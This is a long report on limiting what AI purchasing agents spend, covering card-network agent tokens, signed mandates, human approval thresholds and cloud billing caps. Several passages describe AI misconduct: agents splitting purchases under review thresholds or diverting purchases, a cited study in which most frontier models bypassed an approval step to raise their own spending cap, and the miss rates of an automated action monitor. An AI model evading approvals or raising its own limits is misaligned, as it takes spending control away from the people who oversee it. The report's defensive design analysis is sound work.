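An agent token works only for the agent it belongs to, and that agent also needs a current instruction from the cardholder before it can pay. With an ordinary virtual card, by contrast, anyone who has the number, expiry date and security code can try to use it, and the issuer can't tell one user from another.

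### How an agent pays through Visa

Visa Intelligent Commerce is Visa's system for payments by agents. Visa built it for consumers, but suppose an employee at the firm with 40 agents uses it as a consumer would, to have an agent buy the $99 keyboard for order 8821.

According to Visa's *Getting Started*, the business that runs an agent must first enter it in the Visa Agent Registry Service. This lets Visa check the agent's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, whenever the agent asks for a payment credential. A large platform can also register once and connect many smaller agent businesses, which then have no token-requestor identifiers of their own.

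The onboarding request asks for facts such as the company's legal name, website and city. No required field describes the model that makes the agent's decisions, so the request would look the same if the company changed models. Registration helps investigators find the responsible business, but it is weak evidence about how the agent will behave.

Next, according to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the agent's platform submits the card, and Visa replaces its number with a token that stays inactive until the cardholder verifies their identity.

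The employee then tells the agent what to buy and approves the instruction with a passkey, a login key that stays on their phone or computer and is unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. An agent without access to the device can't give this approval. The guide's December 2025 edition still described the passkey service as a pilot that might contain bugs.

Visa returns a reference number for the instruction. The agent shows the employee some suitable keyboards, and the employee picks one and a card to pay with. The agent then requests a payment credential under that reference number, stating the amount and the merchant's name, website and country.

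Visa says that at this stage it checks the agent's request against the approved instruction, then checks the authorisation request from Acme's acquirer against the agent's request. If the agent requested a credential for $99 and Acme then asked for $150, the second check should fail.

After the purchase, the agent reports the merchant and the amount to Visa, which marks the transaction as complete. This report isn't independent evidence, because the agent's side sends it. The issuer's record of the settled amount is more reliable.

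A company can already do something similar with Stripe's live approval requests by comparing each charge with the notes on the card. Visa's system makes the comparison on the network, against an instruction that a person approved, so it adds most for companies that haven't written their own approval software.

### What a Visa instruction can limit

Visa's guide requires each instruction to include an amount above which Visa should decline the purchase, an expiry time and a description. The preferred merchant, the quantity and a schedule for repeat purchases are optional. For order 8821, the employee might set a $100 threshold, an expiry time of tomorrow evening, Acme as the merchant and "one keyboard" as the description.

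A program can check the amount and the time exactly. The description is free text, so it can help a person reviewing a purchase but can't reliably be used to block one. If the agent spent $99 at Acme on something else, the amount, merchant and time would all still fit. The credential request can include a list of products, but the list is optional and the agent writes it.

The merchant limit is weaker than the amount limit. In the guide's sample, the threshold is $10,000 but the merchant field is blank, although Best Buy appears in the accompanying prompt. Visa also says it needs a way to link the merchant identifiers that agents supply with those that acquirers send. Without that link, the network may not be able to confirm that the merchant requesting payment is the one the employee approved.

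The guide has no separate field for a running total, so twenty instructions of $100 each would allow $2,000. The issuer still approves or declines each payment on the underlying card, so the card's monthly limit remains the control on total spending. Visa's comparisons end at authorisation, and a merchant could still capture more than the approved amount.

Crossmint, which connects agents to both networks, offers a spending allowance. The agent can make several payments, each with a new credential, until the allowance is used up or expires. The person can choose the merchant in advance or leave it open, in which case each credential request must specify one.

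When neither network can supply a credential, Crossmint can fall back on the person's real card. Crossmint warns developers that the networks enforce limits on the amount and merchant only when the agent pays with an agent token. If the agent uses a real card in the developer's own checkout, the developer has to enforce those limits. A company that relies on network checks should therefore turn off the fallback or put equally strict limits on the underlying card.

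### Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's system, Agent Pay, also admits only registered agents, according to Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*. According to Eco, a payments company, the cardholder sets a spending ceiling, permitted merchant categories and an expiry date, and Mastercard issues a token tied to those rules. The agent presents the token at checkout, and Mastercard checks the rules before approving the purchase. Eco doesn't specify whether the ceiling applies to each purchase or to all of them together. The category rule has the same weakness as any category lock.

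Mastercard's examples also include business buyers. When it launched Agent Pay in April 2025, Mastercard gave the example of a small textile company whose agent pays a foreign supplier with a virtual corporate card token. In an example from Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, a coffee shop asks an agent to put its business online. The agent finds providers of images, content, a domain name and web hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. If a company adopted such an estimate as the agent's spending limit, the agent would be able to influence its own limit.

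In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, an open format for recording what a person authorised an agent to do. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), defines two modes. In the immediate mode, the person approves an exact purchase, such as "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", and the agent only passes it on. In the autonomous mode, the person sets limits, such as "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", and the agent chooses within them.

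The autonomous mode uses three signed layers:

1. The card provider signs a record that links the person to the card and to a key on the person's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The person's device signs the limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase, with one part for the network and another for the merchant. This layer lasts about five minutes.

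Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so a stranger can't insert an agent into the chain, and nobody can alter the limits afterwards without invalidating a signature.

In the tennis example, a machine can enforce the $300 and the name of the shop. Mastercard's specification lists amount, payee and merchant as machine-enforceable, and treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as context. The limits that the person signs also include permitted line items, but the specification doesn't list those as machine-enforceable.

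*Verifiable Intent — environment Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension, lists the limits that the format already supports, which cover permitted merchants and items, permitted payees, amount ranges, budgets and how often the agent may pay. Software must reject an autonomous mandate that contains a type of limit it doesn't recognise. This rule is sensible, because software that skipped an unfamiliar limit would give the agent more authority than the person intended.

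### Mandates and running totals

Verifiable Intent is designed to work with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate authorises one particular payment. According to AP2, a checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate goes to the card's credential provider, the networks and the merchant's payment processor.

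AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives a rule for checking each limit. The payee must be on the approved list, and the amount must be within the permitted range. A recurrence limit sets how often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times. A budget limits the total paid under one open mandate. If an agent has spent $1,950 of a $2,000 budget, the check should refuse a $99 keyboard.

A company can get a similar ceiling without a budget by limiting both the size and the number of payments. Twenty payments of at most $100 can't total more than $2,000. But each total covers only one mandate, so an agent with two $2,000 mandates could spend $4,000.

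Someone also has to keep a running total of the agent's spending. AP2 has three parties verify payment mandates but doesn't make any one of them responsible for the total. A merchant's processor sees only the payments it handles, so if the agent bought from ten shops with different processors, none of them would have the full total. The credential provider or the network is in a better position to track it.

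| Limit | Who checks it | When | Does the check count past spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa: amount | Visa | Credential request and authorisation | No separate running total |
| Visa: merchant, if specified | Visa, if it can link the merchant's identifiers | Credential request and authorisation | No |
| Visa: expiry time | Visa | Credential request | No |
| Agent Pay: ceiling, categories and expiry | Mastercard | Authorisation | Unclear for the ceiling |
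| AP2: amount range and payees | Credential provider, network and merchant's processor | When they verify the payment mandate | No |
| AP2: recurrence | Same three parties | When they verify the payment mandate | It counts payments, not money |
| AP2: budget | Same three parties | When they verify the payment mandate | Yes, within one mandate |
| Verifiable Intent: line items | Merchant | Checkout | No |
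| Product description in any of these systems | No automatic check | Later review, if any | No |
| The underlying card's monthly limit | Issuer | Authorisation | Yes |

The merchant sees what the agent is buying, but to protect the shopper's privacy, the network does not. The network, like the issuer, therefore can't tell whether the agent is buying a keyboard or a gift card. If the agent controls the merchant, the merchant's check on the items provides no protection.

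### What a signed instruction proves

These systems make it easier to dispute a charge that exceeds the instruction, because the company has a signed record to support its case. If each of the 40 agents has its own token, the company can also more easily see which one paid, and can cancel one agent's token without replacing the card that other suppliers have on file.

In Visa's guide, the agent's platform sends the request to cancel an instruction, so a company needs a way to stop payments that doesn't depend on the agent, such as freezing the underlying card. Under Verifiable Intent, the person's signed limits can remain valid for up to 30 days. Signing them for one day at a time would reduce the company's exposure, but the person would have to sign again every day.

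Mastercard's announcement of Verifiable Intent, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), presents the record as a clear audit trail for settling disputes. The record could also work against a company whose own agent diverted money. If an agent bought $99 of unwanted goods from an approved merchant, the signatures would show that the company had authorised the purchase. The specification doesn't cover dispute resolution, so the record provides evidence but doesn't determine who pays.

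According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), Verifiable Intent produces proof after the fact, which helps to resolve disputes but doesn't prevent bad payments. Mastercard's specification, however, provides for checks on the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. Both descriptions can be right, because a signature can't stop a payment by itself. The format prevents losses only if someone who can decline the payment checks the limits first.

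A mandate can still be valid when the purchase no longer makes sense. Borthwick and Msebenzi give the example of an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. Similarly, the customer might cancel order 8821 after the employee has approved the keyboard. The signatures would still be correct, and only a check against the firm's order system would reveal the problem.

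The limits also may not express what the person wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, requires the agent's payment to stay within the mandate's limits but doesn't assume that those limits match the user's intent. An employee who signs "up to $2,000 at Acme" because it is quicker than describing each order has approved almost anything Acme sells.

Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, reports that section 9.2 of the *Verifiable Intent* specification also lets other systems attach evidence about an agent's conduct. According to Pico, a companion document lists trust in the agent's behaviour as a gap the format doesn't fill. Pico is promoting a product meant to fill that gap, but the claim is consistent with the specification's stated purpose of showing that an agent acted within the scope a person delegated.

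A purchase may give the agent new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers cases in which the payment is properly authorised and the seller delivers what it promised. If the agent has bought access to an online service, the payment limits don't restrict what it can do with that access. The login can keep working after a refund, so a company that reverses a suspicious purchase should also cancel any account that came with it.

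### How widely agents used them by late 2026

Both systems had moved beyond demonstrations by late 2026, but the public evidence shows their availability more clearly than their use. In September 2025, Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season, starting with Citi and U.S. Bank customers, according to FinTech Gate. Eco reports that Agent Pay reached all US cardholders in November 2025, but this only means that their cards could work with the system, whether or not they had asked an agent to buy anything.

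Verifiable Intent was newer, and was still a version 0.1 draft in spring 2026, when Fourez promised to build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months". *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the agent-payments company ATXP, describes a March 2026 pilot with the bank Santander as the first live payment in which a person set the authorisation and an agent then paid without anyone stepping in.

On Visa's side, Crossmint opened its card service for agents to the public in June 2026 for eligible US-issued credit and debit cards. Its November documentation still included the real-card fallback, which suggests that agent tokens didn't yet cover every card or purchase.

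Figures on actual purchases are scarce. Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, from another vendor in this market, mentions hundreds of agent-initiated transactions in Visa's pilots with partners including Ramp and Skyfire. By comparison, the firm with 40 agents would make 800 purchases in one month. Neither network appears to have published a count for late 2026, or a figure for how often its checks declined a purchase an agent shouldn't have attempted.

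## Do human approvals hold as agents buy more?

A person can carefully check a few large purchases a day. Evidence from AI coding tools suggests that people who approve many requests in a row soon stop reading them closely. Companies can reduce the number of requests by raising the amount above which an agent must ask for approval, but more spending then goes through without human review.

### What providers ask people to approve

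Stripe's Link wallet still required a person to approve every purchase in November 2026, although Hill had announced plans to relax this at its April launch. Each approval requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, and Link doesn't accept a password. It also sets a daily spending limit that customers can't raise. Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, offers customers the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". That wording dates from around the launch, so it probably describes the plan and not the current product.

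A person using Link approves an amount, not a specific item. Link holds customers responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it differs from the product the agent showed them. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent writes the description the person reads, in at least 100 characters, and can add a list of items. If the price rises, the agent needs a new approval for the new total. The person can therefore refuse the amount, but relies mainly on the agent's description to know what the money will buy.

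Stripe's tools for moving a company's cash let an agent set up recipients, send payments and transfer money between balances. According to Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, a person must by default approve any action that moves live money.

Cards for agents usually require less human approval. Mercury's agent cards, for example, don't need approval for each purchase. Stripe tells companies that issue their own agent cards that they can loosen the controls, or remove them "for trusted agents with broad mandates". It's hard to see how a company would establish that trust, since an agent that behaves well under tight limits may behave differently without them.

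One approval can also cover many payments. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from Coupa, which sells purchasing software, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks. The payments were grouped into 14 batches, and a person or a separate system had to release each one. The average batch held 171 payments and was worth about $1.4 million. Spending one minute on each payment would take almost three hours per batch, so anyone who releases a batch in a few minutes is approving the total without checking each payment. The release wasn't the only check, though, because the agent chose among invoices that the company had already approved.

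### What a threshold saves and what it misses

Suppose the firm's 40 agents each increase to 30 purchases a day, with larger budgets to match. Reviewing all 1,200 purchases at one minute each would take 20 hours a day, or the full working day of two and a half people.

The effect of an approval threshold depends on the mix of purchase sizes. Suppose the agents spend $80,000 a day on 600 purchases of $10, 350 of $40, 200 of $100, 40 of $500 and 10 of $2,000.

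| A person reviews purchases above | Reviews a day | Reviewing time | Spending nobody reviews | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,200 | 20 hours | $0 | 0% |
| $25 | 600 | 10 hours | $6,000 | 7.5% |
| $50 | 250 | 4 hours 10 minutes | $20,000 | 25% |
| $200 | 50 | 50 minutes | $40,000 | 50% |
| $1,000 | 10 | 10 minutes | $60,000 | 75% |

A $25 approval threshold is a good tradeoff because it saves ten hours of review a day and leaves 7.5% of the spending unreviewed. Raising the threshold from $50 to $200 saves another three hours and 20 minutes a day but leaves an extra $20,000 a day unreviewed.

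Reviewing the smallest purchases may not be worth the reviewer's wages. At $40 an hour, a one-minute review costs about 67 cents, which is nearly 7% of a $10 purchase but only 0.03% of a $2,000 one. A minute is enough to look at the merchant and the price, but not to ask the warehouse whether it needs the item.

The table assumes that the threshold doesn't change what the agents buy. A misaligned agent might keep its purchases below the threshold, like the federal cardholders who split theirs. With a $50 threshold, an agent making 30 purchases a day could spend up to $1,500 a day without review, and all 40 agents could spend $60,000, three times the figure in the table. The firm could instead limit the total that each agent may spend without review. With a limit of $200 a day per agent, the 40 agents could spend at most $8,000 a day without review, and a person would have to approve any purchase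 beyond an agent's limit.

A reviewer could randomly check some of the 950 purchases a day that fall below a $50 threshold. If the agents diverted 5% of these purchases and the reviewer recognised only half of the diverted ones they checked, 20 checks a day would take an extra 20 minutes and catch at least one diverted purchase on about 40% of days.

### How closely people look

The best figures on human approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users for permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

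Anthropic commissioned a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check in place of these requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes would have had few consequences for them, and people spending their employer's money may be more careful. But the low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because they were low throughout.

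A reviewer at the busy firm would reach 50 requests in less than an hour. If reviewers there did as badly as the tired testers, a single diverted $2,000 payment would get through 19 times in 20. Repeated diversion is easier to catch. If agents diverted 5% of all purchases, or 60 a day, reviewers would stop about three a day, and the chance of all 60 getting through on a given day would be only 5%. This assumes that each diverted purchase has the same independent chance of looking wrong. A keyboard the firm doesn't need looks like one it does, so reviewers might approve it every time. A refusal also saves only the price of one item unless it prompts someone to look at the agent's other purchases.

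Some users stop approving each action. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the work as it happened. There is less chance to interrupt a purchasing agent, because a payment is over in seconds. The evidence also comes almost entirely from programmers, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests.

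### Reviewing plans, and automating the rest

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People probably reject plans more often partly because they see them as drafts to revise. But a plan also gives a reviewer more to think about than a request to allow a single command.

Each agent could submit a weekly purchasing plan listing what it expects to buy, from whom and why, for a person to approve. Reviewing forty plans at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours a week, compared with 100 hours to review every purchase over five working days. Software could then check each charge against the approved plan, but a person would still have to approve sensible purchases that weren't in it.

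Automated checks can handle much of the routine work. In a test by Anthropic, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that judges each action using the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the judgements worse. This design would also suit payments, with the checker given the customer's order, the delivery address and the issuer's record but not the agent's memo.

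The same account reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a check on 1,200 purchases a day would wrongly refuse about five. The earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the check with artificial attacks, and Anthropic's improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. These tests involved computer commands, and Anthropic tuned the check for honest mistakes and overeagerness, so the miss rates don't predict how well a payment check would catch a disloyal agent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

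Other vendors report a similar shift. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that only about 7% of chats under its automated review lead to an interruption. Ramp's software screens every transaction against company policy with 99% accuracy, according to an August report from PYMNTS. At 1,200 purchases a day, that would be about 12 wrong decisions. PYMNTS also reports that out-of-policy spending events fell by 62% over two years at companies using Ramp's agents to manage expenses. That figure comes from Ramp and covers only spending that broke a written rule, so it excludes diverted purchases that followed the rules.

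### Pressure on finance teams

Finance teams have more formal checks than programmers do, but not everywhere. In a November 2026 survey reported by PYMNTS, 57% of finance chiefs said they require two approvals or a confirming phone call, and the rest did not report either safeguard. The figure does not measure how carefully the second person reviews a payment.

Many finance chiefs would like less manual review. PYMNTS's *85% of CFOs Say Automation Cuts Payments Friction* describes a 2026 survey of 60 finance chiefs at US companies with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion. Of those surveyed, 85% said automation with less manual review would improve both speed and security, and 55% said fraud or security controls had delayed payments and hurt customers or partners at least occasionally in the past year. With only 60 respondents, the 55% could be off by 13 percentage points either way.

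PYMNTS's *78% of CFOs Say Payment Blind Spots Increase Customer Friction* draws on the same research, done with the payments technology firm Plaid. Companies with recurring payment delays estimated that delays, errors, fraud and the work of fixing them cost 1.92% of revenue, compared with 0.31% at companies with few delays. The article warns that broad manual review rules can shift losses from fraud to delay. The survey can't show that reviews caused the higher cost, since badly run companies may have both more delays and more errors.

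Coupa's customers have a more direct incentive to limit human review. One told Coupa that its payment agent cost about $27 to run and saved an estimated $2,000 of staff time in a week. A manager who sees those figures will find it hard to justify adding ten hours of review a day.

### How a government threshold rose

The US micro-purchase threshold, below which federal employees can buy without seeking competing offers, shows how such limits change over decades. Like an approval threshold, it determines which purchases get extra scrutiny before the money goes out, but it isn't one, because an official is still supposed to review the cardholder's statement.

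| Year | Threshold | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $2,500 | Simpler small purchases |
| 2006 | $3,000 | Inflation |
| 2015 | $3,500 | Inflation |
| 2017 | $10,000 | Less paperwork and faster buying |
| October 2025 | $15,000 | Inflation |

Congress set the $10,000 threshold for civilian agencies in 2017, and the Defense Department got the same threshold in 2018. A separate law requires a review for inflation every five years. Consumer prices rose by about 30% between the 2017 law and October 2025, which would have brought the threshold to about $13,000. But thresholds of this size are rounded to the nearest $5,000 by law, so it rose by half, to $15,000. If the original $2,500 threshold had followed prices since 1994, it would have reached about $5,400.

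Most of these threshold increases had little to do with how often people misused the cards, though the 2017 increase had some support from a reassuring GAO audit of small purchases earlier that year. The threshold can also come down, as it did when the Department of Veterans Affairs reversed its pandemic increase.

A company that expects the same pressure could decide in advance what evidence would justify raising its own threshold. For example, it could raise the threshold only if random checks of purchases below it had found almost none unexplained for six months, and not because of a busy quarter or a long queue.

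### The $1 limit

In February 2025 the Trump administration cut the limits on many US federal employees' purchase and travel cards to $1. An executive order of 26 February then froze agency employees' cards for 30 days. It exempted disaster relief and other critical services, and allowed agency heads to make further exceptions. By May, the Department of Government Efficiency, which led the cost-cutting drive, said that agencies had deactivated about 500,000 of roughly 4.6 million cards and accounts.

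A $1 limit makes diversion by card almost impossible, but it also blocks nearly all legitimate buying. Press reports described government scientists who couldn't order laboratory supplies, and purchases that piled up because few colleagues still had working cards. These accounts came largely from affected staff, so they illustrate the disruption but don't measure it. Some of the deactivated cards were unused, and cancelling those would have reduced exposure with almost no effect on anyone's work.

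Seven months after the $1 limits, the micro-purchase threshold rose to $15,000. The limits applied to card balances and the threshold to competition rules, and neither sorted purchases by risk. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to pause an agent's payment and ask for confirmation when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new. At the busy firm, a person would then have to approve a first payment to any supplier, even for $10, but not the hundredth order of the same keyboard from Acme.

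### Approval that the agent can't give

All of this assumes that a person gives the approval. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found in *I-HITL* (October 2026) that nine of ten frontier models got past an approval step and raised their own spending cap in at least one run. The person must therefore give approval through a channel that the agent cannot use.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that secure approval needs a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device must also be able to show the payment service that it created the secret key that signs each approval. A phone that the agent can't access is the obvious candidate. Their prototype is a phone app that uses the security hardware in ordinary Android and Apple phones and asks the person to press a button or pass a biometric check.

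Link's fingerprint and face checks, Visa's passkeys, and Mercury's rule that only a person can raise an agent card's limit follow the same principle. Each protects the company only if the agent cannot use the device or account that gives the approval. Before relying on an approval step, a company should list every account and device its agents can reach and make sure that none of them can approve a payment or change a limit.

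An AI agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can bring long-separate financial controls under one identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). A person who approves only the final payment then sees a vendor, an invoice and a request that all came from the same agent.

A secure channel proves that a person pressed the approval button, but Breckenridge and colleagues do not address whether that person understood the request or approved it without much thought. The firm could measure this by occasionally inserting a fake purchase that a careful reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. If reviewers approved most of the fakes, the firm would know that it was giving them too many requests or showing them too little information.

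## Does a card limit cap cloud and API bills?

A card limit caps a cloud or API bill only if the company pays before it uses the service. Many cloud accounts use postpaid billing, in which the provider supplies the service first and charges the card later, so the company already owes the money by the time the issuer can decline the charge. To cap such a bill, the company needs a limit at the provider that stops the service.

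### A $500 card and an $8,000 bill

Suppose one of the firm's agents has a card with a $500 monthly limit, and the firm has put that card on a cloud account billed monthly. At the start of 1 November the agent rents four H100 chips at October's price of $2.74 an hour each, or about $263 a day for all four. Storage and data transfer add about $110 over the month.

| Date | Service used so far | Payment requested from the card | What the firm owes the provider |
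|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | $0 | None | $0 |
| Evening of 2 November | $500 | None | $500 |
| End of 30 November | $8,000 | None | $8,000 |
| 1 December | $8,000 | $8,000, which the issuer declines | $8,000 |

The issuer has enforced the card's $500 limit correctly and lost nothing, but the firm still owes the provider $8,000. If $500 is charged to the card, the firm owes the provider the other $7,500.

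Some providers charge sooner. Google charges postpaid Gemini accounts at the end of the month or when costs reach an amount it sets, according to its guide *Billing*. If the firm's provider charged the card at every $500, the issuer would approve the first charge on 2 November and decline the second on 4 November. The firm would then owe $500, plus $263 for each day the provider took to suspend the account. With frequent billing, the card limit therefore does cut off spending, but late and at an approximate amount.

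A suspension can also cut off agents that did not cause it. Google can suspend a company's access to the Gemini models after a declined payment for other cloud services, even if the company has prepaid for Gemini.

Postpaid billing, in which customers pay after use, is common. Google Cloud sets up self-serve accounts this way by default, according to its *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts*. Cancelling may not stop the charges. According to OpenAI's *Canceling API pay as you go service*, a postpaid customer who cancels keeps access until the end of the calendar month and has to stop sending requests to avoid further charges.

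### Alerts and hard stops

A budget alert sends a message but doesn't stop the service. Google Cloud acknowledges that traditional cost tools typically alert managers without enforcing a cap, and that many companies had to build their own cutoffs, such as removing the payment method from an account.

Google Cloud now offers spend caps for some services. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a cap pauses a service for the rest of the month once its estimated cost passes the budget. Google Cloud uses estimates based on list prices because actual costs usually take up to a day to appear, and sometimes longer. It still completes and bills requests already under way, and the customer pays for any overshoot.

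Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify: the Gemini API, an agent platform and two products for running code. Ordinary rented machines aren't covered, so a spend cap couldn't have stopped the agent if it had rented the four H100s that way. A company also has to watch who can lift a cap, because a lifted cap doesn't trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount.

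Amazon Web Services (AWS) was releasing a broader control to a limited number of customers in September 2026. According to AWS, a company sets a monthly spending limit for a project, and AWS pauses the whole project and stops its resources if usage reaches that limit. A company can set limits on up to ten projects, so the firm with 40 agents couldn't give each agent its own limited project.

AWS also sets a minimum for the limit, which is the greater of $20 and a conservative estimate of likely spending. If the previous month's spending was high, that amount becomes the minimum. A month of diverted computing could therefore raise the lowest limit the firm could set for the next month.

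In 2025, according to Microsoft's documentation, going over an Azure budget triggered notifications but didn't stop consumption unless the customer had attached an automatic action. Accounts that ran on free credit had a true spending limit, but pay-as-you-go accounts did not.

Companies that sell access to AI models through an API have stricter controls. OpenAI added hard spend limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Before then, customers had complained in a forum thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, that limits which used to stop their projects had disappeared. A hard limit can cover the whole organisation or one project, and the API returns errors once tracked spending reaches it, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. A spend alert lets requests continue.

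Anthropic caps each customer's monthly spending according to its usage tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers, and no cap for large customers with custom terms. Customers can set a lower limit for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a division of the account. A limit on the default workspace may not count some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, so an organisation-wide limit is safer.

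Google lets customers cap monthly Gemini spending for each project, with a further cap on the whole billing account. The project cap takes effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for any excess in that time, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026). Google warns that long agent sessions can also run past the cap. Companies that pay by invoice can't use these caps, which probably excludes many large ones.

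| Provider | What happens when spending reaches the budget | How late the data or cutoff is |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Alert by default; the new project limit pauses everything in the project | Billing data updated at least once a day, according to AWS in 2025 |
| Google Cloud | Alert, or a pause for four eligible services | Estimates arrive faster; actual costs take about a day |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | Alert, unless the account runs on free credit | 8 to 24 hours |
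| OpenAI API | Alert, or errors if the customer sets a hard limit | Not instantaneous, with slight overshoot |
| Anthropic API | Requests fail until the next month or until the limit goes up | No published delay |
| Gemini API | Service pauses | About ten minutes |

### Documented overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which Zhu and Wang cite, has the broadest collection of cases. Khan searched the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects for building agents and confirmed 63 production overruns between 2023 and 2026. The largest cost one user about $2,150. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days when the tool got stuck in a loop while condensing its conversation history.

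Khan added 47 entries that showed a missing or broken budget control without a confirmed overrun. The most common cause across all 110 entries was an agent that kept retrying a failed step, which accounted for 27. Others came from software that gave several helpers the same budget, or from growing records that the model had to reread. One component meant to observe an agent used up to two million tokens in a single call. These causes are software faults, so the collection isn't evidence about agents that overspend on purpose.

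The collection also doesn't show how often overruns happen, because Khan looked for projects with reports of them. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without searching for budget problems, 12 had relevant reports, though only one person classified them. The largest losses may be missing, since companies that run closed systems rarely publish their bills.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells a larger case from another source. In late 2025, two of an engineering team's four research agents began asking each other for clarification and continued for eleven days. The team learned of it from a $47,000 invoice. If the cost built up evenly, at about $4,300 a day, a hard limit of $2,000 at the model provider would have stopped the agents in about 11 hours. A card limit would have declined the payment only after the invoice arrived, when the cost had already been incurred.

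Billing systems can also fail on their own. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after he had deleted all his API keys. To dispute a bill like that, a company needs its own record of what its agents used.

### The price of an unfinished call

Even a provider with instant billing data would struggle to enforce an exact cap, because the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A call that reads 100,000 tokens costs $0.50 before the model writes anything, and $2.10 if it then writes 64,000 tokens. With $1 left in the budget, software must either refuse a call that might have cost $0.51 or allow one that might exceed the budget by $1.10.

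Most agent software checks the total only after each call. Khan compared several such tools at a cap of about half a cent and found that those tracking dollars allowed one call that exceeded the cap, then refused the next. Tools that limited the number of steps overran the cap by much more, in the worst case by about 14 times its amount. Stating a budget in the model's instructions isn't enough either, since Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight budgets set this way.

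The problem grows when several agents share a budget. If 40 agents check the balance at the same moment and see $1 left, each may start a $2.10 call, for a total of $84.

Software can prevent this by reserving the most a call could cost before sending it and returning the unused part afterwards. In the example, limiting the model's answer to 20,000 tokens would lower that maximum to exactly $1, so the call could go ahead. The other 39 agents would then have nothing left to spend. Khan tested a similar situation, in which a parent agent hands its budget to several helpers. The careless version overspent in all 30 runs, but three careful versions never did, including one that used an ordinary counter only one helper could change at a time.

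Reservations tie up money. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what calls cost, so a company whose agents used $500 a day on a prepaid account might have to keep $3,000 available. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand almost removed the excess but added one to two seconds to each call. Many of the strongest models of 2026 reason before answering, and Khan warns that reservations can fail with such models because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer may not cover.

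The software should keep the reservation when a call times out, because the provider may still bill for the work. The same applies to the lost payment reply in Zhu and Wang's example.

Exact caps are much easier when the price depends on the size of a job that the customer specifies in advance. Amazon's quantum-computing service checks each task against the remaining budget and rejects one that would exceed it before creating it, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025).

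### Prepaid credit, quotas and shutdown triggers

Prepaid credit makes the card limit useful again, because the company has to buy the service before the agent can use it. If the company used the $500 card to buy credit for a model API, the issuer would decline any purchase above $500, and the agent would lose access soon after using up the credit. New OpenAI API accounts are prepaid, as are most new Gemini accounts.

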